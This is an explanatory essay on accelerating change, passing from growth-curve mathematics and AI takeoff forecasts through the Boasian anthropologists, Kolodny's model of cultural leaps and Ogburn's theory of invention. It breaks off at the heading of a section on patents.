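# Is the pace of change accelerating? A century of claims, from the Boasian anthropologists to AI takeoff

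## What it means to say that change is speeding up

Accelerating change is the idea that human societies, and especially their technology, change at an increasing rate. Anthropologists, sociologists, economists and, more recently, AI researchers have proposed versions of it. These versions conflict, partly because there is little evidence about the distant past and partly because "faster" can mean several things, and one can be true without the others.

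People care about the question mostly for what it implies about the future. The researcher Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, asks whether economic growth over the next few centuries will stay steady, rise radically or fall back towards zero. He thinks the answer bears on nearly every long-run problem, from climate change to great power competition to AI. Recent history suggests that growth will stay steady, because the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. But Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that ten thousand years ago a doubling took around 3,000 years, though the estimates are very uncertain. He argues that if growth has already become a hundred times faster, it would be strange to rule out another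 tenfold rise, to 30% a year. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI will bring this about this century.

In *This can't go on*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that growth of a few percent a year feels normal but is very unusual, and that it can't last because the galaxy doesn't hold enough atoms to sustain it for another 10,000 years. A forecast of steady growth therefore needs defending too. If the pace of change has risen throughout history, very rapid change ahead looks less strange than it does when we consider only the last century.

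### Three claims in one word

Whether change is accelerating depends on the measure. Writers who say it is may mean that the world adds more each year than it did the year before, that the percentage growth rate is rising, or that the time between major events is shrinking.

Suppose a society has 100 inventions and the stock grows by 10% a year. It adds 10 inventions in the first year, 11 in the second and about 12 in the third. This is exponential growth, and it speeds up only in the sense that the yearly additions get bigger, while the growth rate stays at 10%. Roodman (2020) points out this distinction in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. When he writes that the human economy has on average grown faster the larger it became, he means that the percentage rate rose, which is a much stronger claim than that the yearly additions got bigger.

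The claim about waiting times is the most ambiguous, because it depends on what counts as an event. In the same example, the stock takes 7.3 years to go from 100 inventions to 200, then 4.3 years to reach 300 and 3.0 years to reach 400. The wait between major events therefore shrinks if every hundredth invention counts as one, but stays at 7.3 years if every doubling does. Lists of historical milestones (farming, writing, printing, the computer) rarely come with a rule for how large a step each entry represents, so the gaps in such a list can shrink even if the growth rate is constant.

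Even a plain claim that the growth rate has risen leaves open whether to measure the rise as a ratio or a difference, and the choice can greatly affect the conclusion. Davidson uses ratios. He argues that growth rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, so another tenfold rise has some precedent. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, calls this step "tenuous". If ancient growth was 0.03%, the factor is a hundred, and if it was zero, the factor is infinite, but nobody would infer from this that infinite growth is possible. Measured as a difference, the rise is about 3 percentage points whichever ancient figure is used, and nothing in history resembles the jump of nearly 30 points that another tenfold increase would require.

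Davidson concedes that the ratio is sensitive. In reply, he imagines two economists in 1600, when growth had risen from 0.03% to 0.3%. The one who reasons from ratios keeps an open mind about 3% growth, while the one who reasons from differences finds it crazy. Growth later reached 3%. The example is a good answer to anyone who wants to dismiss rapid growth without looking further, but it is one case, picked with hindsight, and does little to show that ratios are the better guide in general.

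### Doubling times and the shapes of growth

Growth rates can be compared by doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. A quantity growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one growing at 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years. Most patterns of growth can be distinguished by whether the doubling time lengthens, stays constant or shrinks.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so it does not speed up. A road network of 100 kilometres that gains 10 kilometres a year reaches 200 kilometres after 10 years, but takes another 20 years to reach 400 and 40 more to reach 800, because its percentage growth rate falls steadily.

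A quantity that grows exponentially grows at a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time stays the same. Roodman's example is a virus whose carriers double every week, from one person to two, then four, then eight. On an ordinary graph, such a quantity runs along the bottom and then shoots upward, but so does any quantity whose growth rate is rising, so the two can't be told apart by shape alone. They can be distinguished on a logarithmic scale, where $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears on that scale as a straight line, while a rising growth rate bends the line upward.

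In Roodman's series, world output grew faster than exponentially, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. That is between 15 and 16 doublings in 12,000 years. At a constant growth rate, each doubling would have taken about 780 years, but the latest took 19 years.

Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate rises with the size of the quantity, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Take a population of 1 million that needs 100 years to double, then 50, then 25, then 12.5, with every doubling taking half as long as the one before. It reaches 2 million in year 100, 4 million in year 150, 8 million in year 175 and 16 million in year 187.5. However many doublings follow, they all fit within 200 years, because

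100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 200.

A smooth curve through these points has the formula *x* = 200 / (200 − *t*), where *x* is the population in millions and *t* the year. The population's annual growth rate is *x*/200, so it rises from 0.5% at the start to 1% once the population has doubled and 2% once it has doubled again. At *t* = 200 the formula divides by zero. Scott Alexander's *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* gives a version on a historical scale, in which a population of 100 million in 1 AD takes 1,000 years to double for the first time and becomes infinite before the year 2000.

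The usual explanation for hyperbolic growth is a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people. But no real population becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must fail at some point before the date when it predicts infinity, however well it fits the past. A rising growth rate also doesn't always lead to infinity by a particular date. If successive doublings took 100, 50, 33.3 and 25 years, and so on (100 divided by one, two, three, four...), each would be shorter than the last, but their sum would grow without limit, so the population would be finite at every date.

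Historical estimates are less regular than either series. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Paul Christiano lists how many years world output took to double, starting from the year 0: 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. After 1975 the times stop shrinking. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that, which was unfinished when he wrote, is listed as more than 20.

Logistic growth is nearly exponential at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve. In the standard formula, the growth rate equals a starting rate multiplied by (1 − *x*/*K*), where *x* is the current quantity and *K* is the ceiling. While *x* is a small fraction of *K*, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The table compares two quantities that start at 10 with a starting rate of 10% a year, compounded continuously, one with no ceiling and the other with a ceiling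 of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 27 | 27 |
| 20 | 74 | 69 |
| 30 | 201 | 169 |
| 40 | 546 | 355 |
| 50 | 1,484 | 600 |
| 60 | 4,034 | 803 |

For two decades the columns differ by 6% or less, far less than the error in most historical data. The curves separate clearly only as the logistic one nears its inflection point at half the ceiling (about year 46 here), where the yearly additions begin to shrink.

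A recent dispute about AI shows how awkward this is in practice. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the "time horizon" of AI systems, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes on half its attempts. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading systems released up to November 2025 and put the inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. They grant that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve.

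Ge and colleagues' fit is somewhat doubtful. It minimises squared errors in the horizon rather than in its logarithm, so the few longest and latest horizons dominate the result. An inflection point in June 2025 would also mean that the horizon could at most double from its fitted level on that date. METR kept adding systems until May 2026, and the updated plot, reproduced in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), still shows an exponential rise with no levelling off. But Ge and colleagues are right in general that a good exponential fit is weak evidence about whether a ceiling exists.

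### What to count

"Change" has no natural unit. Scholars have counted inventions, patents, people, economic output, styles of artefact and entries on lists of milestones, and the choice affects the answer. Patent counts depend on patent law as well as on inventiveness. The number of artefact styles depends on what survives in the ground and how finely archaeologists classify it, and a list of milestones depends on what its compiler considered important.

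Population and output look like more solid measures, but their recent trends differ, so whether change appears to be speeding up depends on the series chosen. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, as Roodman notes, had halved by 2020, while growth in world output had slowed much less. In the full version of his report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson describes growth in output per person in the richest economies as constant for 150 years, while the growth rate of total world output rose greatly over 10,000 years.

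Roodman prefers output to population because he thinks it better indicates a society's capacity to innovate. For most of history, however, the two series are nearly the same. His output figure for 10,000 BCE is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, the assumed cost of bare subsistence, so early output figures provide little independent support for the population figures. Estimates of output also differ. Christiano's doubling times use estimates by the economist Brad DeLong that leave out an upward adjustment for new kinds of goods. Christiano judged these easier to compare with the distant past, and they show slower modern growth than reported GDP does.

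Even when data are plentiful, equal doublings of a measure, whether in minutes, patents or dollars, need not be equal increases in what it stands for. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems to see how a task's difficulty for an AI relates to the time a person needs for it. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An AI system whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially over time.

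Arguments about the future of AI add the term "takeoff". LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* and many other writings use it for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, though some authors use it for the period in which AI sharply raises the economy's growth rate. Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* makes a similar distinction between capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff, because bottlenecks and deployment decisions can delay the effects of an AI system that already exists.

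The anthropologists Franz Boas, Alexander Goldenweiser and Robert Lowie described long stretches of cultural stability broken by rapid change. The sociologists William Ogburn and Hornell Hart argued that inventions make further inventions easier, so the stock of inventions compounds. Heinz von Foerster, Michael Kremer and David Roodman fitted world population or output with curves that reach infinity at a finite date. The economist Robin Hanson divides the past into a few growth eras, each with its own roughly constant doubling time, separated by jumps. Theodore Modis and Jonathan Huebner argue that innovation has stopped speeding up and may already be slowing down.

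## Boas, Goldenweiser and Lowie: long stability broken by rapid change

Franz Boas taught anthropology at Columbia University, where Alexander Goldenweiser and Robert Lowie were his students. In the early twentieth century, all three argued against the view that societies everywhere advance through the same stages in small, steady steps. The idea of long stability broken by rapid change comes mainly from Goldenweiser and Lowie, while Boas made the looser claim that peoples change at uneven speeds. All three used such claims against the idea that race explains why some peoples have more advanced technology than others.

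### The ladder they inherited

Goldenweiser (1922), in *Early Civilization*, traces the modern form of the ladder to the English philosopher Herbert Spencer. He summarises Spencer's social evolution as uniform, gradual and progressive, meaning that institutions everywhere pass through the same stages, change without sudden breaks, and improve. Goldenweiser opposed this theory, but he admits that Spencer's treatise is less rigid than the summary, because it follows industrial, political and other institutions separately and never attempts one scheme for whole societies.

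Gradual change can still speed up if the small steps come closer together. The American ethnologist Lewis Henry Morgan believed that all societies advance through the same stages and that their progress accelerates. In *Ancient Society* (1877) he divided the past into savagery, barbarism and civilization, and used inventions such as pottery, iron smelting and the alphabet to mark the boundaries. He called human progress "essentially geometrical", arguing that each piece of knowledge helps people acquire the next. Assuming that humans had existed for 100,000 years, he assigned 60,000 years to savagery, 20,000 to early barbarism, 15,000 to the rest of barbarism and about 5,000 to civilization.

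Geometrical growth is an older name for exponential growth, but Morgan's figures don't establish it. The stages get shorter in his figures, but he assumed the total time and divided it among them by judgement. He also had no measure of how much more people knew at the end of a stage than at the beginning.

### Goldenweiser's objection to gradualism

Goldenweiser thought the evolutionists had taken gradualism from biology. In Darwin's theory, species change as slight variations slowly add up, and writers on society assumed that customs and tools change the same way. Goldenweiser accepted that slow changes happen, but pointed out that revolutions, great wars and important inventions bring sudden ones. In art, science, philosophy and literature, he wrote, a great idea or a dominant personality often sets off rapid change, followed by a long period of relative stability, "mere imitativeness,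 stagnation, or even regression".

He also attacks the method behind the ladder. Spencer worked out his stages first and then employed assistants to search travellers' reports for examples. Given six tribes and six supposed stages of religion, the evolutionist takes an example of the first stage from one tribe, the second from another, and so on, then presents the six examples as a historical sequence. This works only if all six tribes go through the same stages, which is what the evolutionist set out to prove. Such a sequence is even weaker evidence about pace, because it has no dates to show whether a change took ten years or ten thousand.

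Goldenweiser gives fairly specific evidence against uniformity. In Africa iron followed stone directly, without the bronze age that came between them in Europe, and many North American peoples farmed without ever herding animals. He offers less evidence against gradualism. He says that history abounds in sudden changes, but he names no episodes and gives no dates in the passage, so a reader can't check how sudden the changes were or how long the stability around them lasted.

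He does explain why a culture might behave this way. New things begin in individual minds, but education, law, public opinion and mental habit favour what already exists, and they usually keep a culture stable. Contact with foreigners weakens these forces, because people who see another way of doing things are less likely to take their own for granted. Goldenweiser calls contact "the veritable yeast of history". He cites the psychologist Edward Thorndike's estimate that a civilization has ten borrowed traits for every one of its own, but doesn't vouch for the number.

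### Lowie's hundred-year-old pupil

In *Culture and Ethnology* (1917), Lowie compares mankind to a man of a hundred who spends 85 years in kindergarten and ten in the primary grades, then rushes through grammar school, high school and college. Lowie assumes human culture is about 100,000 years old, so each year of the man's life represents a thousand years.

| Pupil's age | School | Date | What Lowie places there |
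|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 85 | Kindergarten | 100,000 to 15,000 years ago | Chipped stone tools |
| 85 to 95 | Primary grades | 15,000 to 5,000 years ago | Polished stone, and the earliest copper smelting at about age 92 |
| 95 to 100 | Grammar school to college | The last 5,000 years | Iron smelting at about age 96, then modern science |

On this scale, Kepler, Galileo and Newton appear in the pupil's last few months. The surge in applied science, which Lowie dates to about a century before he wrote, takes up the last five weeks.

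The length of kindergarten depends heavily on the starting date. Lowie reached 100,000 years by doubling the lowest estimate he knew for the age of early humans in Europe. The pupil would leave kindergarten at 70 with the original 50,000 years, and at 95 with 300,000 years, a common current estimate for the age of *Homo sapiens*. The first stage is very long with any of these figures, but we can infer little else from the proportions.

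Lowie draws two conclusions from the comparison without distinguishing them. He writes that culture grows very slowly until it passes a "threshold", after which "it darts forward, gathering momentum at an unexpected rate". Passing a threshold requires only one change of pace, from slow to fast, after which the pace could stay constant, whereas gathering momentum means that the pace keeps rising. To decide between them, we would need to compare different parts of the last 5,000 years, but the school comparison doesn't date grammar school, high school and college separately. The threshold is closer to Hanson's growth eras, and the momentum is closer to the compounding of inventions that Ogburn, who drew on Lowie, argued for in the 1920s.

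Lowie criticized Morgan, but his timetable looks a lot like Morgan's. Both men assumed a span of 100,000 years, gave most of it to the simplest tools, and put nearly everything a modern reader would call civilization in the last 5,000. Both thought the wait between major stages had shrunk. Lowie disagreed with Morgan about whether every people must go through the same stages and whether change within a culture is smooth.

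Lowie cites archaeological evidence that cultural change was not smooth. Nobody had found the steps that led from the old stone age to the new one. Within the old stone age, the fine flint work of Europe's Solutrean period dwindles in the following Magdalenian period, and carving in bone and ivory takes its place without any obvious preparation. Lowie concedes that the first gap may only reflect missing evidence. He then makes a much stronger claim, that discontinuity is a *necessary* feature of cultural progress, because any sequence must include an innovation that breaks with the past, even if its underlying causes were continuous. But this doesn't show that change comes in bursts. If every innovation counts as a break, then a culture that makes one small invention every year is as discontinuous as one that stands still for a millennium and then transforms itself in a decade.

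### Speed and the argument against racial explanations

These claims about speed mattered because many educated Europeans and Americans took their own technology as proof of inborn superiority. In *The Mind of Primitive Man*, Boas (1911) sets out the argument he wanted to refute, that Europeans must have the most aptitude because they have achieved the most and achievement depends on aptitude.

Boas replies with an argument from chance. He judges that the ancient civilizations of Peru and Central America reached nearly the same general level as those of the ancient Old World, but three or four thousand years later. He compares the two hemispheres to bodies that run the same course "with variable rapidity, sometimes quickly, sometimes slowly". The longer the course, the further apart chance alone is likely to put them. Infants a few months old are much alike, but one old man may be vigorous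 while another of the same age is failing. Boas puts the age of humanity at more than 100,000 years, so a delay of 4,000 years is small by comparison.

He gives no calculation, but a rough one supports him. Suppose that two peoples advance at the same average speed, and that the ground each covers in a thousand years varies at random, with a standard deviation of 28% and no connection between one millennium and the next. After 100 millennia the typical gap between them, in thousands of years of progress, is

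0.28 × √200 ≈ 4.

The 200 is 100 millennia for each of two peoples, so fairly ordinary luck is enough to produce the gap. If good or bad luck tended to persist from one millennium to the next, even less variation would be enough.

Boas's argument requires only that change happen at uneven speeds. It would work even if the average pace had never risen, and it doesn't require long stability followed by bursts of change. He describes progress in the ancient world as "slow and halting", with the centres of civilization shifting from people to people. This description is consistent with bursts, but it isn't a theory of them. Goldenweiser and Lowie make the case for bursts.

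A rising pace makes the argument more persuasive because it explains why a small delay can look so large. Fifty thousand years ago, a people 4,000 years behind its neighbours would have had almost the same tools as they did, but by 1911 the same delay separated bronze from electric light.

Goldenweiser argues from recent European history. He grants that modern Europeans and their descendants know more than anyone before them and apply their knowledge more widely, but says they are as far ahead of the Greeks, the Romans and their own recent forebears as they are of anyone else. He writes that nothing of modern civilization existed five hundred years earlier, and that even one hundred years earlier most of what his readers thought essential to it was missing, including railways, the telegraph, the use of electricity and the theory of evolution. He calls this development a "singular historic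 twist", and asks who can say that it could not have happened to another people, or that Europeans would manage it again if history started over.

A population's inborn abilities can't have changed much in a few generations, so they can't explain why Europe in 1900 was so different from Europe in 1700. Someone who believed in European superiority could reply that Europeans had always had the ability but had lacked the occasion to use it. But then something other than ability must explain why Europe went centuries without railways, and it is hard to rule out the same kind of explanation for everyone else. The speed of the change doesn't by itself prove that all peoples are equally able, but it removes what had seemed the most obvious evidence that they aren't.

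Goldenweiser also limits his claim of acceleration to knowledge and its practical uses. He thinks modern superiority in art, religion, ethics and political organisation is a matter of taste, so he does not claim that these advance at any particular rate. Lowie (1929) was still arguing against racial explanations a few years later in *Are We Civilized?*, where he says he directs his comments on "Nordics" only against "the votaries of race cults".

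### Bronze in Scandinavia, horses on the Plains

If heredity doesn't explain a burst of change, contact with other peoples might, and Lowie's best example is southern Scandinavia. Following the Swedish archaeologist Oscar Montelius, he describes a long, slow development there from fishing and hunting to pottery, polished stone and the beginnings of farming, followed by the arrival of bronze. Sweden has no tin, and its people didn't use the copper of the north until about 1,500 years after the Bronze Age had ended, so they had to import all the metal. Yet they became some of the finest bronze workers in Europe. Lowie concludes that Scandinavia could never have had a bronze age without foreign influence, which means that no inner law of cultural growth produced it.

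The Plains Indians' adoption of the horse was faster and is better documented. The anthropologist Clark Wissler, a contemporary of Boas's students, studied it in *The Influence of the Horse in the Development of Plains Culture* (1914). Spanish colonists brought horses to what is now New Mexico around 1600. They spread north through trade and raiding, and by the mid-eighteenth century peoples near the Canadian end of the Plains had them. Before horses arrived, dogs dragged a family's belongings on a frame of poles called a travois, and hunters pursued bison on foot. A horse could drag a far heavier load, so families could own larger tents and travel further, and a mounted hunter could keep up with a herd. Horses also became a form of wealth, and stealing them became a main aim of war.

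Whether this was a burst of rapid change depends on what one counts. The tent, the travois and the dependence on bison were all older than the horse's arrival, and Wissler thought that the horse had mainly intensified and spread an existing culture. Fairly few new kinds of object or custom appeared, but within a few generations there were great changes in how far people travelled, how much they owned and how many peoples shared the way of life.

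### From single cultures to humanity as a whole

The horse case also shows why bursts in single cultures are weak evidence about whether humanity as a whole is accelerating. People in Asia had tamed horses thousands of years earlier. When horses reached the Plains, one region changed quickly, but the world's stock of inventions grew only by what the Plains peoples worked out for themselves. Similarly, much of the Scandinavian bronze burst was catching up with what others already knew.

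Even if every burst added something entirely new, the overall pace of change need not rise. If a hundred peoples each had one burst every thousand years on average, at random times, each people's history would show long stability broken by sudden change, as Goldenweiser describes, but humanity as a whole would have a steady average of about ten bursts a century. For the overall pace to rise, bursts must become larger or more frequent, or the number of peoples having them must grow. Lowie's timetable suggests that at least one of these happened, but his examples of discontinuity in particular places do not suggest this.

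Goldenweiser and Lowie also didn't offer a measure of a burst, such as how much has to change, how quickly, and after how long a calm. Without one, it is easy to mistake chance for a burst. If inventions arrive at random at a constant average rate, one gap in twenty is at least three times as long as the average, and about one in ten is less than a tenth of it. A historian looking at such a record would find quiet periods and sudden bursts, and could probably think of a reason for each, even though the underlying rate never changed.

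### A model that produces bursts

A century after Boas, the Stanford biologists Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Evolution in leaps*. They start from a conflict in the archaeological record. The number of tool types seems to grow roughly exponentially over the long run, but a closer look shows long periods without change followed by jumps, and sometimes the loss of whole groups of skills. Earlier models couldn't produce large jumps because they treated inventions like genetic mutations, which arrive one at a time at a fixed rate.

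In their simulation, each person has a small fixed chance in each time step of making a "lucky leap", a groundbreaking invention such as the fishing net. Each leap makes a toolkit of 1 to 20 further tools worth inventing, 10.5 on average, and people find these much faster than they make leaps. Once there are nets, for example, people want weights to sink them, and someone may adapt the net to catch animals on land. A new leap may also combine with existing tools, though only some combinations are useful.

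Bursts follow almost directly from these rules. Little changes until a leap occurs, and then the follow-on inventions come quickly. The long-run trend depends instead on which kinds of combination Kolodny and colleagues allow. The table gives the average growth when no tools are lost.

| What people can invent | Average growth | What speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky leaps only | Linear | Nothing |
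| Leaps and their toolkits | Linear, in bigger steps | Nothing, over the long run |
| Also combinations of two leap tools | Polynomial, eventually with the square of time | More is added each year, but the percentage growth rate falls |
| Also combinations built from earlier combinations | Exponential | More is added each year, at a constant growth rate |
| Also combinations that count as new leaps | Faster than exponential, for some settings | The percentage growth rate rises |

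In the third row, one pair of leap tools in five makes a useful combination. The 11th leap can pair with ten earlier ones, so it yields two combinations on average, while the 101st yields 20. Each leap also brings 10.5 toolkit tools. Counting the leap itself, the burst grows from 13.5 tools to 31.5. But the total stock of known tools grows faster, from about 124 to about 2,140, so the burst shrinks from 11% of the stock to 1.5%. Whether a historian would report larger and larger bursts or fading progress therefore depends on whether they counted tools or looked at percentages.

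So a record full of bursts is compatible with linear growth, exponential growth and, in some runs, even faster growth. Whether the bursts are visible depends partly on the period observed, because a curve that climbs in jumps over a few hundred time steps can look smooth over tens of thousands. Morgan's geometrical progress and Goldenweiser's sudden changes could both describe the same history, viewed over different lengths of time. *How does innovation lead to cultural evolution?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) explains that the model gives smooth, accelerating growth when large leaps are fairly common, and bursts when leaps are rare and people are quick to exploit them.

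The model also produces the regression that Goldenweiser mentions. Any tool can drop out of use by accident, and is more likely to when few people know it. People who lose the net weight but still have nets will soon reinvent it, whereas losing the net means losing its whole toolkit until another lucky leap. A change of environment can cause even larger losses. Populations that rarely face such changes accumulate specialised tools and then lose many of them at once, while those that face them often keep mostly tools that work in several environments and so lose fewer each time. Concentrated knowledge makes a population behave like a smaller one. If a tenth of a group of 100 know every tool and the rest know only half, the group keeps about as many tools as a group of fewer than 75 who share all their knowledge.

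With accidental losses, growth usually stops. Take leap tools alone. If *N* people each have a chance *P* of making a leap in a given time step, the population gains *NP* leap tools per step on average. If each tool has a chance *Q*/*N* of being forgotten, a population with *n* tools loses *nQ*/*N* of them per step. Gains and losses balance when

*n* = *N*²*P*/*Q*.

A population twice as large keeps four times as many leap tools, because it invents them twice as fast and forgets each one half as often. The stock fluctuates around this level until the population size or one of the rates changes, so a population can have frequent small bursts forever without making lasting progress.

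In *Game-Changing Innovations*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016) let inventions themselves raise the level. One kind of very rare leap, such as a better way of growing food, multiplies the population by between 1.2 and 1.6. Another kind, such as writing, reduces the rate at which people forget. Either sets off a large burst that lasts until the population reaches its new ceiling, while smaller bursts continue. This resembles Lowie's threshold, except that a population can cross many of them. The model doesn't settle whether the thresholds come closer together. A larger population makes more leaps, but the model assumes that each is less likely to increase the food supply, because large populations already use their land well. The two effects cancel exactly, so population-raising inventions arrive at the same average rate whatever the population's size. The paper makes this assumption for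 simplicity, and under a weaker one the wait between major bursts would shrink as the population grew.

Archaeologists have often explained sudden advances, including the appearance of "behaviorally modern" humans, by a change in the brain. Kolodny and colleagues' model produces such advances without biological change, so they conclude that a sudden advance isn't good evidence of such a change. As with Boas's runners, this shows only that another explanation is possible. They compare the general shape of their curves with the archaeological record, but don't use dated finds to estimate the chance of a lucky leap.

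Other mechanisms produce similar curves. A later extension of the model to several populations, *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017), finds that more contact between them can set off large bursts, much as Goldenweiser and Lowie supposed. *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* (Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues, 2022) needs no great leaps. In its model, people partly judge what works and partly copy what is popular. When popularity counts for enough, a culture can get stuck with what it has until some infrequent event dislodges it. The shape of the record alone therefore can't show whether a burst of change came from an invention, from contact with other peoples or from people abandoning what had been popular.

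Telling these apart requires a record of individual innovations, which is rare for prehistory but available for computer programming. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) examines 14 years of contests in which entrants could copy and improve one another's code. Successful small changes to the current best entry outnumbered successful leaps by 16 to 1, and the results of leaps varied much more. An archaeologist who had only the code from the beginning and end of such a contest would see one large jump and could not tell how many small changes had produced it.

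## Ogburn and Hart: inventions make further inventions easier

Goldenweiser and Lowie wrote about the pace of cultural change without statistics, but the American historian Henry Adams had already used some in 1904. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography, he proposed to measure society's progress by the power it drew from coal, which he estimated had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Power grew both because people burned more coal and because, by 1900, they got three or four times as much from each ton. Six doublings make a 64-fold increase in power, so the tonnage must have grown 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years.

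A ten-year doubling time that lasts for sixty years is exponential growth at a constant rate of about 7% a year. To show that the rate had risen, Adams needed evidence of slower growth before 1800, but he had none. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, carried the same rate back to 1400, and left statisticians to correct it. His check on the nineteenth century assumes the ten-year doubling it is meant to test. He took a steamship of 30,000 horsepower in 1905, halved the figure every ten years to get 234 horsepower for 1835, and called this accurate enough, but he gave no measurement of a ship from 1835. He still used his law to predict that every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power".

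Adams also had no mechanism for the acceleration. He compared the human mind to a comet speeding up as it falls towards the sun, but the comparison doesn't explain why technology should speed up.

### More to invent with

William Ogburn, a sociologist and statistician at Columbia, proposed a mechanism for accelerating change. According to *Sociology and Scientism*, he edited the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* from 1920 to 1926. In *Social Change*, Ogburn (1922) limits the argument to "material culture", meaning tools, machines, buildings and other made things. He thought customs accumulate much less, and that organised religion may even have shrunk.

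He argues first that material culture accumulates. Objects wear out, but people keep making them because they remember how and find them useful. He then argues that inventors mostly rearrange what already exists. The inventors of the telegraph already had electricity, coils, batteries and circuits, and added little more than a sounding device and a code. People who know metals, wheels and steam therefore have far more to work with than people who know only stone, skins and wood.

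This is why Ogburn calls the proverb "necessity is the mother of invention" a half-truth. People in earlier times needed a reliable food supply and ways to keep infants alive at least as urgently as his contemporaries did, but they lacked the knowledge to meet those needs, just as nobody could have invented the streetcar during the last ice age.

If a larger stock of inventions leads to more new ones, and these join the stock, the stock should grow exponentially, like savings that earn compound interest.

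But this follows only if each year's inventions are a fixed percentage of the stock, and Ogburn's two steps don't establish that. Ten items can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. If every pair had the same chance of yielding an invention, a stock ten times as large would yield 110 times as many inventions a year, so the percentage growth rate would rise as the stock grew. Growth could instead be slower than exponential if inventors use up the easy combinations first or are too few to try them all. Ogburn knew several formulas were possible. He used compound interest as a standard of comparison and said he did not mean it as a description.

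### How culture differs from a bank account

Some of the stock of inventions is lost. Flint tools gave way to metal almost everywhere, and some island peoples of Melanesia are said to have lost the canoe. A single people loses much more than the world does, because others usually keep what it gives up. Ogburn suspected that scholars underestimated these losses, and he wished there were a way to measure them.

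Unlike dollars in an account, inventions also differ in importance. Steam power led to far more inventions than the steam turbine did. Ogburn therefore expected growth to come in jumps, much like Goldenweiser's bursts, each set off by a fundamental invention. He cited Wissler's work on the horse among the Plains Indians, but admitted that the industrial revolution fit less well, because no period of stability had followed it. He suggested that too little time had passed, and that another fundamental invention might arrive before things settled down.

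Ogburn nearly gives up the pattern with that second suggestion, because the stable periods disappear if fundamental inventions arrive quickly enough. He also thought that adding together all branches of technology might smooth the curve, so that steel-making could advance in jumps while technology as a whole grew fairly steadily.

People also resist new things to varying degrees. Religious leaders, for example, may try to stop scientific discoveries. Ogburn judged the West of his own day less hostile to change than medieval Europe had been, though the difference was perhaps smaller than his contemporaries liked to think. He thought the growing stock of inventions had itself probably changed people's attitudes, which would be a second feedback loop and could raise the growth rate over time. Population growth and contact between peoples could also raise it. A rising number of inventions therefore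 doesn't show how much of the rise comes from the stock.

### The same invention, made twice

Ogburn's main evidence that the state of culture matters is that different people often make the same invention independently. Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus, as Darwin and Wallace did natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. Ogburn prints a list of 148 such cases, compiled by Dorothy Thomas. If inventions depended only on exceptional minds, these coincidences would be hard to explain, because such minds could have appeared in any century. The coincidences are less surprising if the necessary parts had only recently become available.

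The cases vary widely in strength. Five people appear on the list for using ether as an anaesthetic, one in 1842 and the other four in 1846. But the list also pairs Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who published on hydrostatics more than 1,800 years later, and Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity with its rediscovery in 1900. Mendel's case suggests that a discovery can be in print for decades before other scientists take it up.

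Ogburn argues that a list of inventions made only once would prove little against his claim that culture determines invention, since nobody has any reason to reinvent something already widely known. This is fair, but it means that he can count duplicate inventions as evidence for his claim without ever counting single ones against it. He does discuss the awkward case of the wheel, which people very probably invented only once. He says that rolling logs and animals to pull loads can't have been enough, so other conditions must have been missing elsewhere, perhaps the right cutting tools, suitable ground or an urgent need. Unless someone can say in advance which conditions an invention requires, his claim is very hard to test.

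Duplicates also don't show that an invention was inevitable. Suppose that once the parts for an invention exist, it is a matter of chance who combines them, and that on average one person does so before the news would have spread. In the simplest random model, 37% of possible inventions would have no inventor, 37% would have exactly one, and 26% would have two or more independent inventors. Duplicates would be common even though more than a third of possible inventions were never made.

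Ogburn needed only the weaker claim that inventions become possible once culture provides the parts, and that more than one person can then make them. He wanted to rule out the idea that technology had sped up because people had become cleverer. Two Cro-Magnon skulls from ice-age Europe had capacities of 1,550 and 1,590 cubic centimetres, compared with an average of 1,450 to 1,500 for people in his own time. He granted that skull size is a poor guide to ability. But the skulls gave no sign that brains had improved while technology changed enormously, and cultural accumulation could explain that change without any such improvement.

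The number of people did increase, however. Ogburn mentions this as one reason for more inventions, but he never separates its effect from that of a larger stock of existing inventions. Duplicate inventions are weak evidence for the effect of the stock, because having more inventors also makes it more likely that two of them will invent the same thing.

### The patent test

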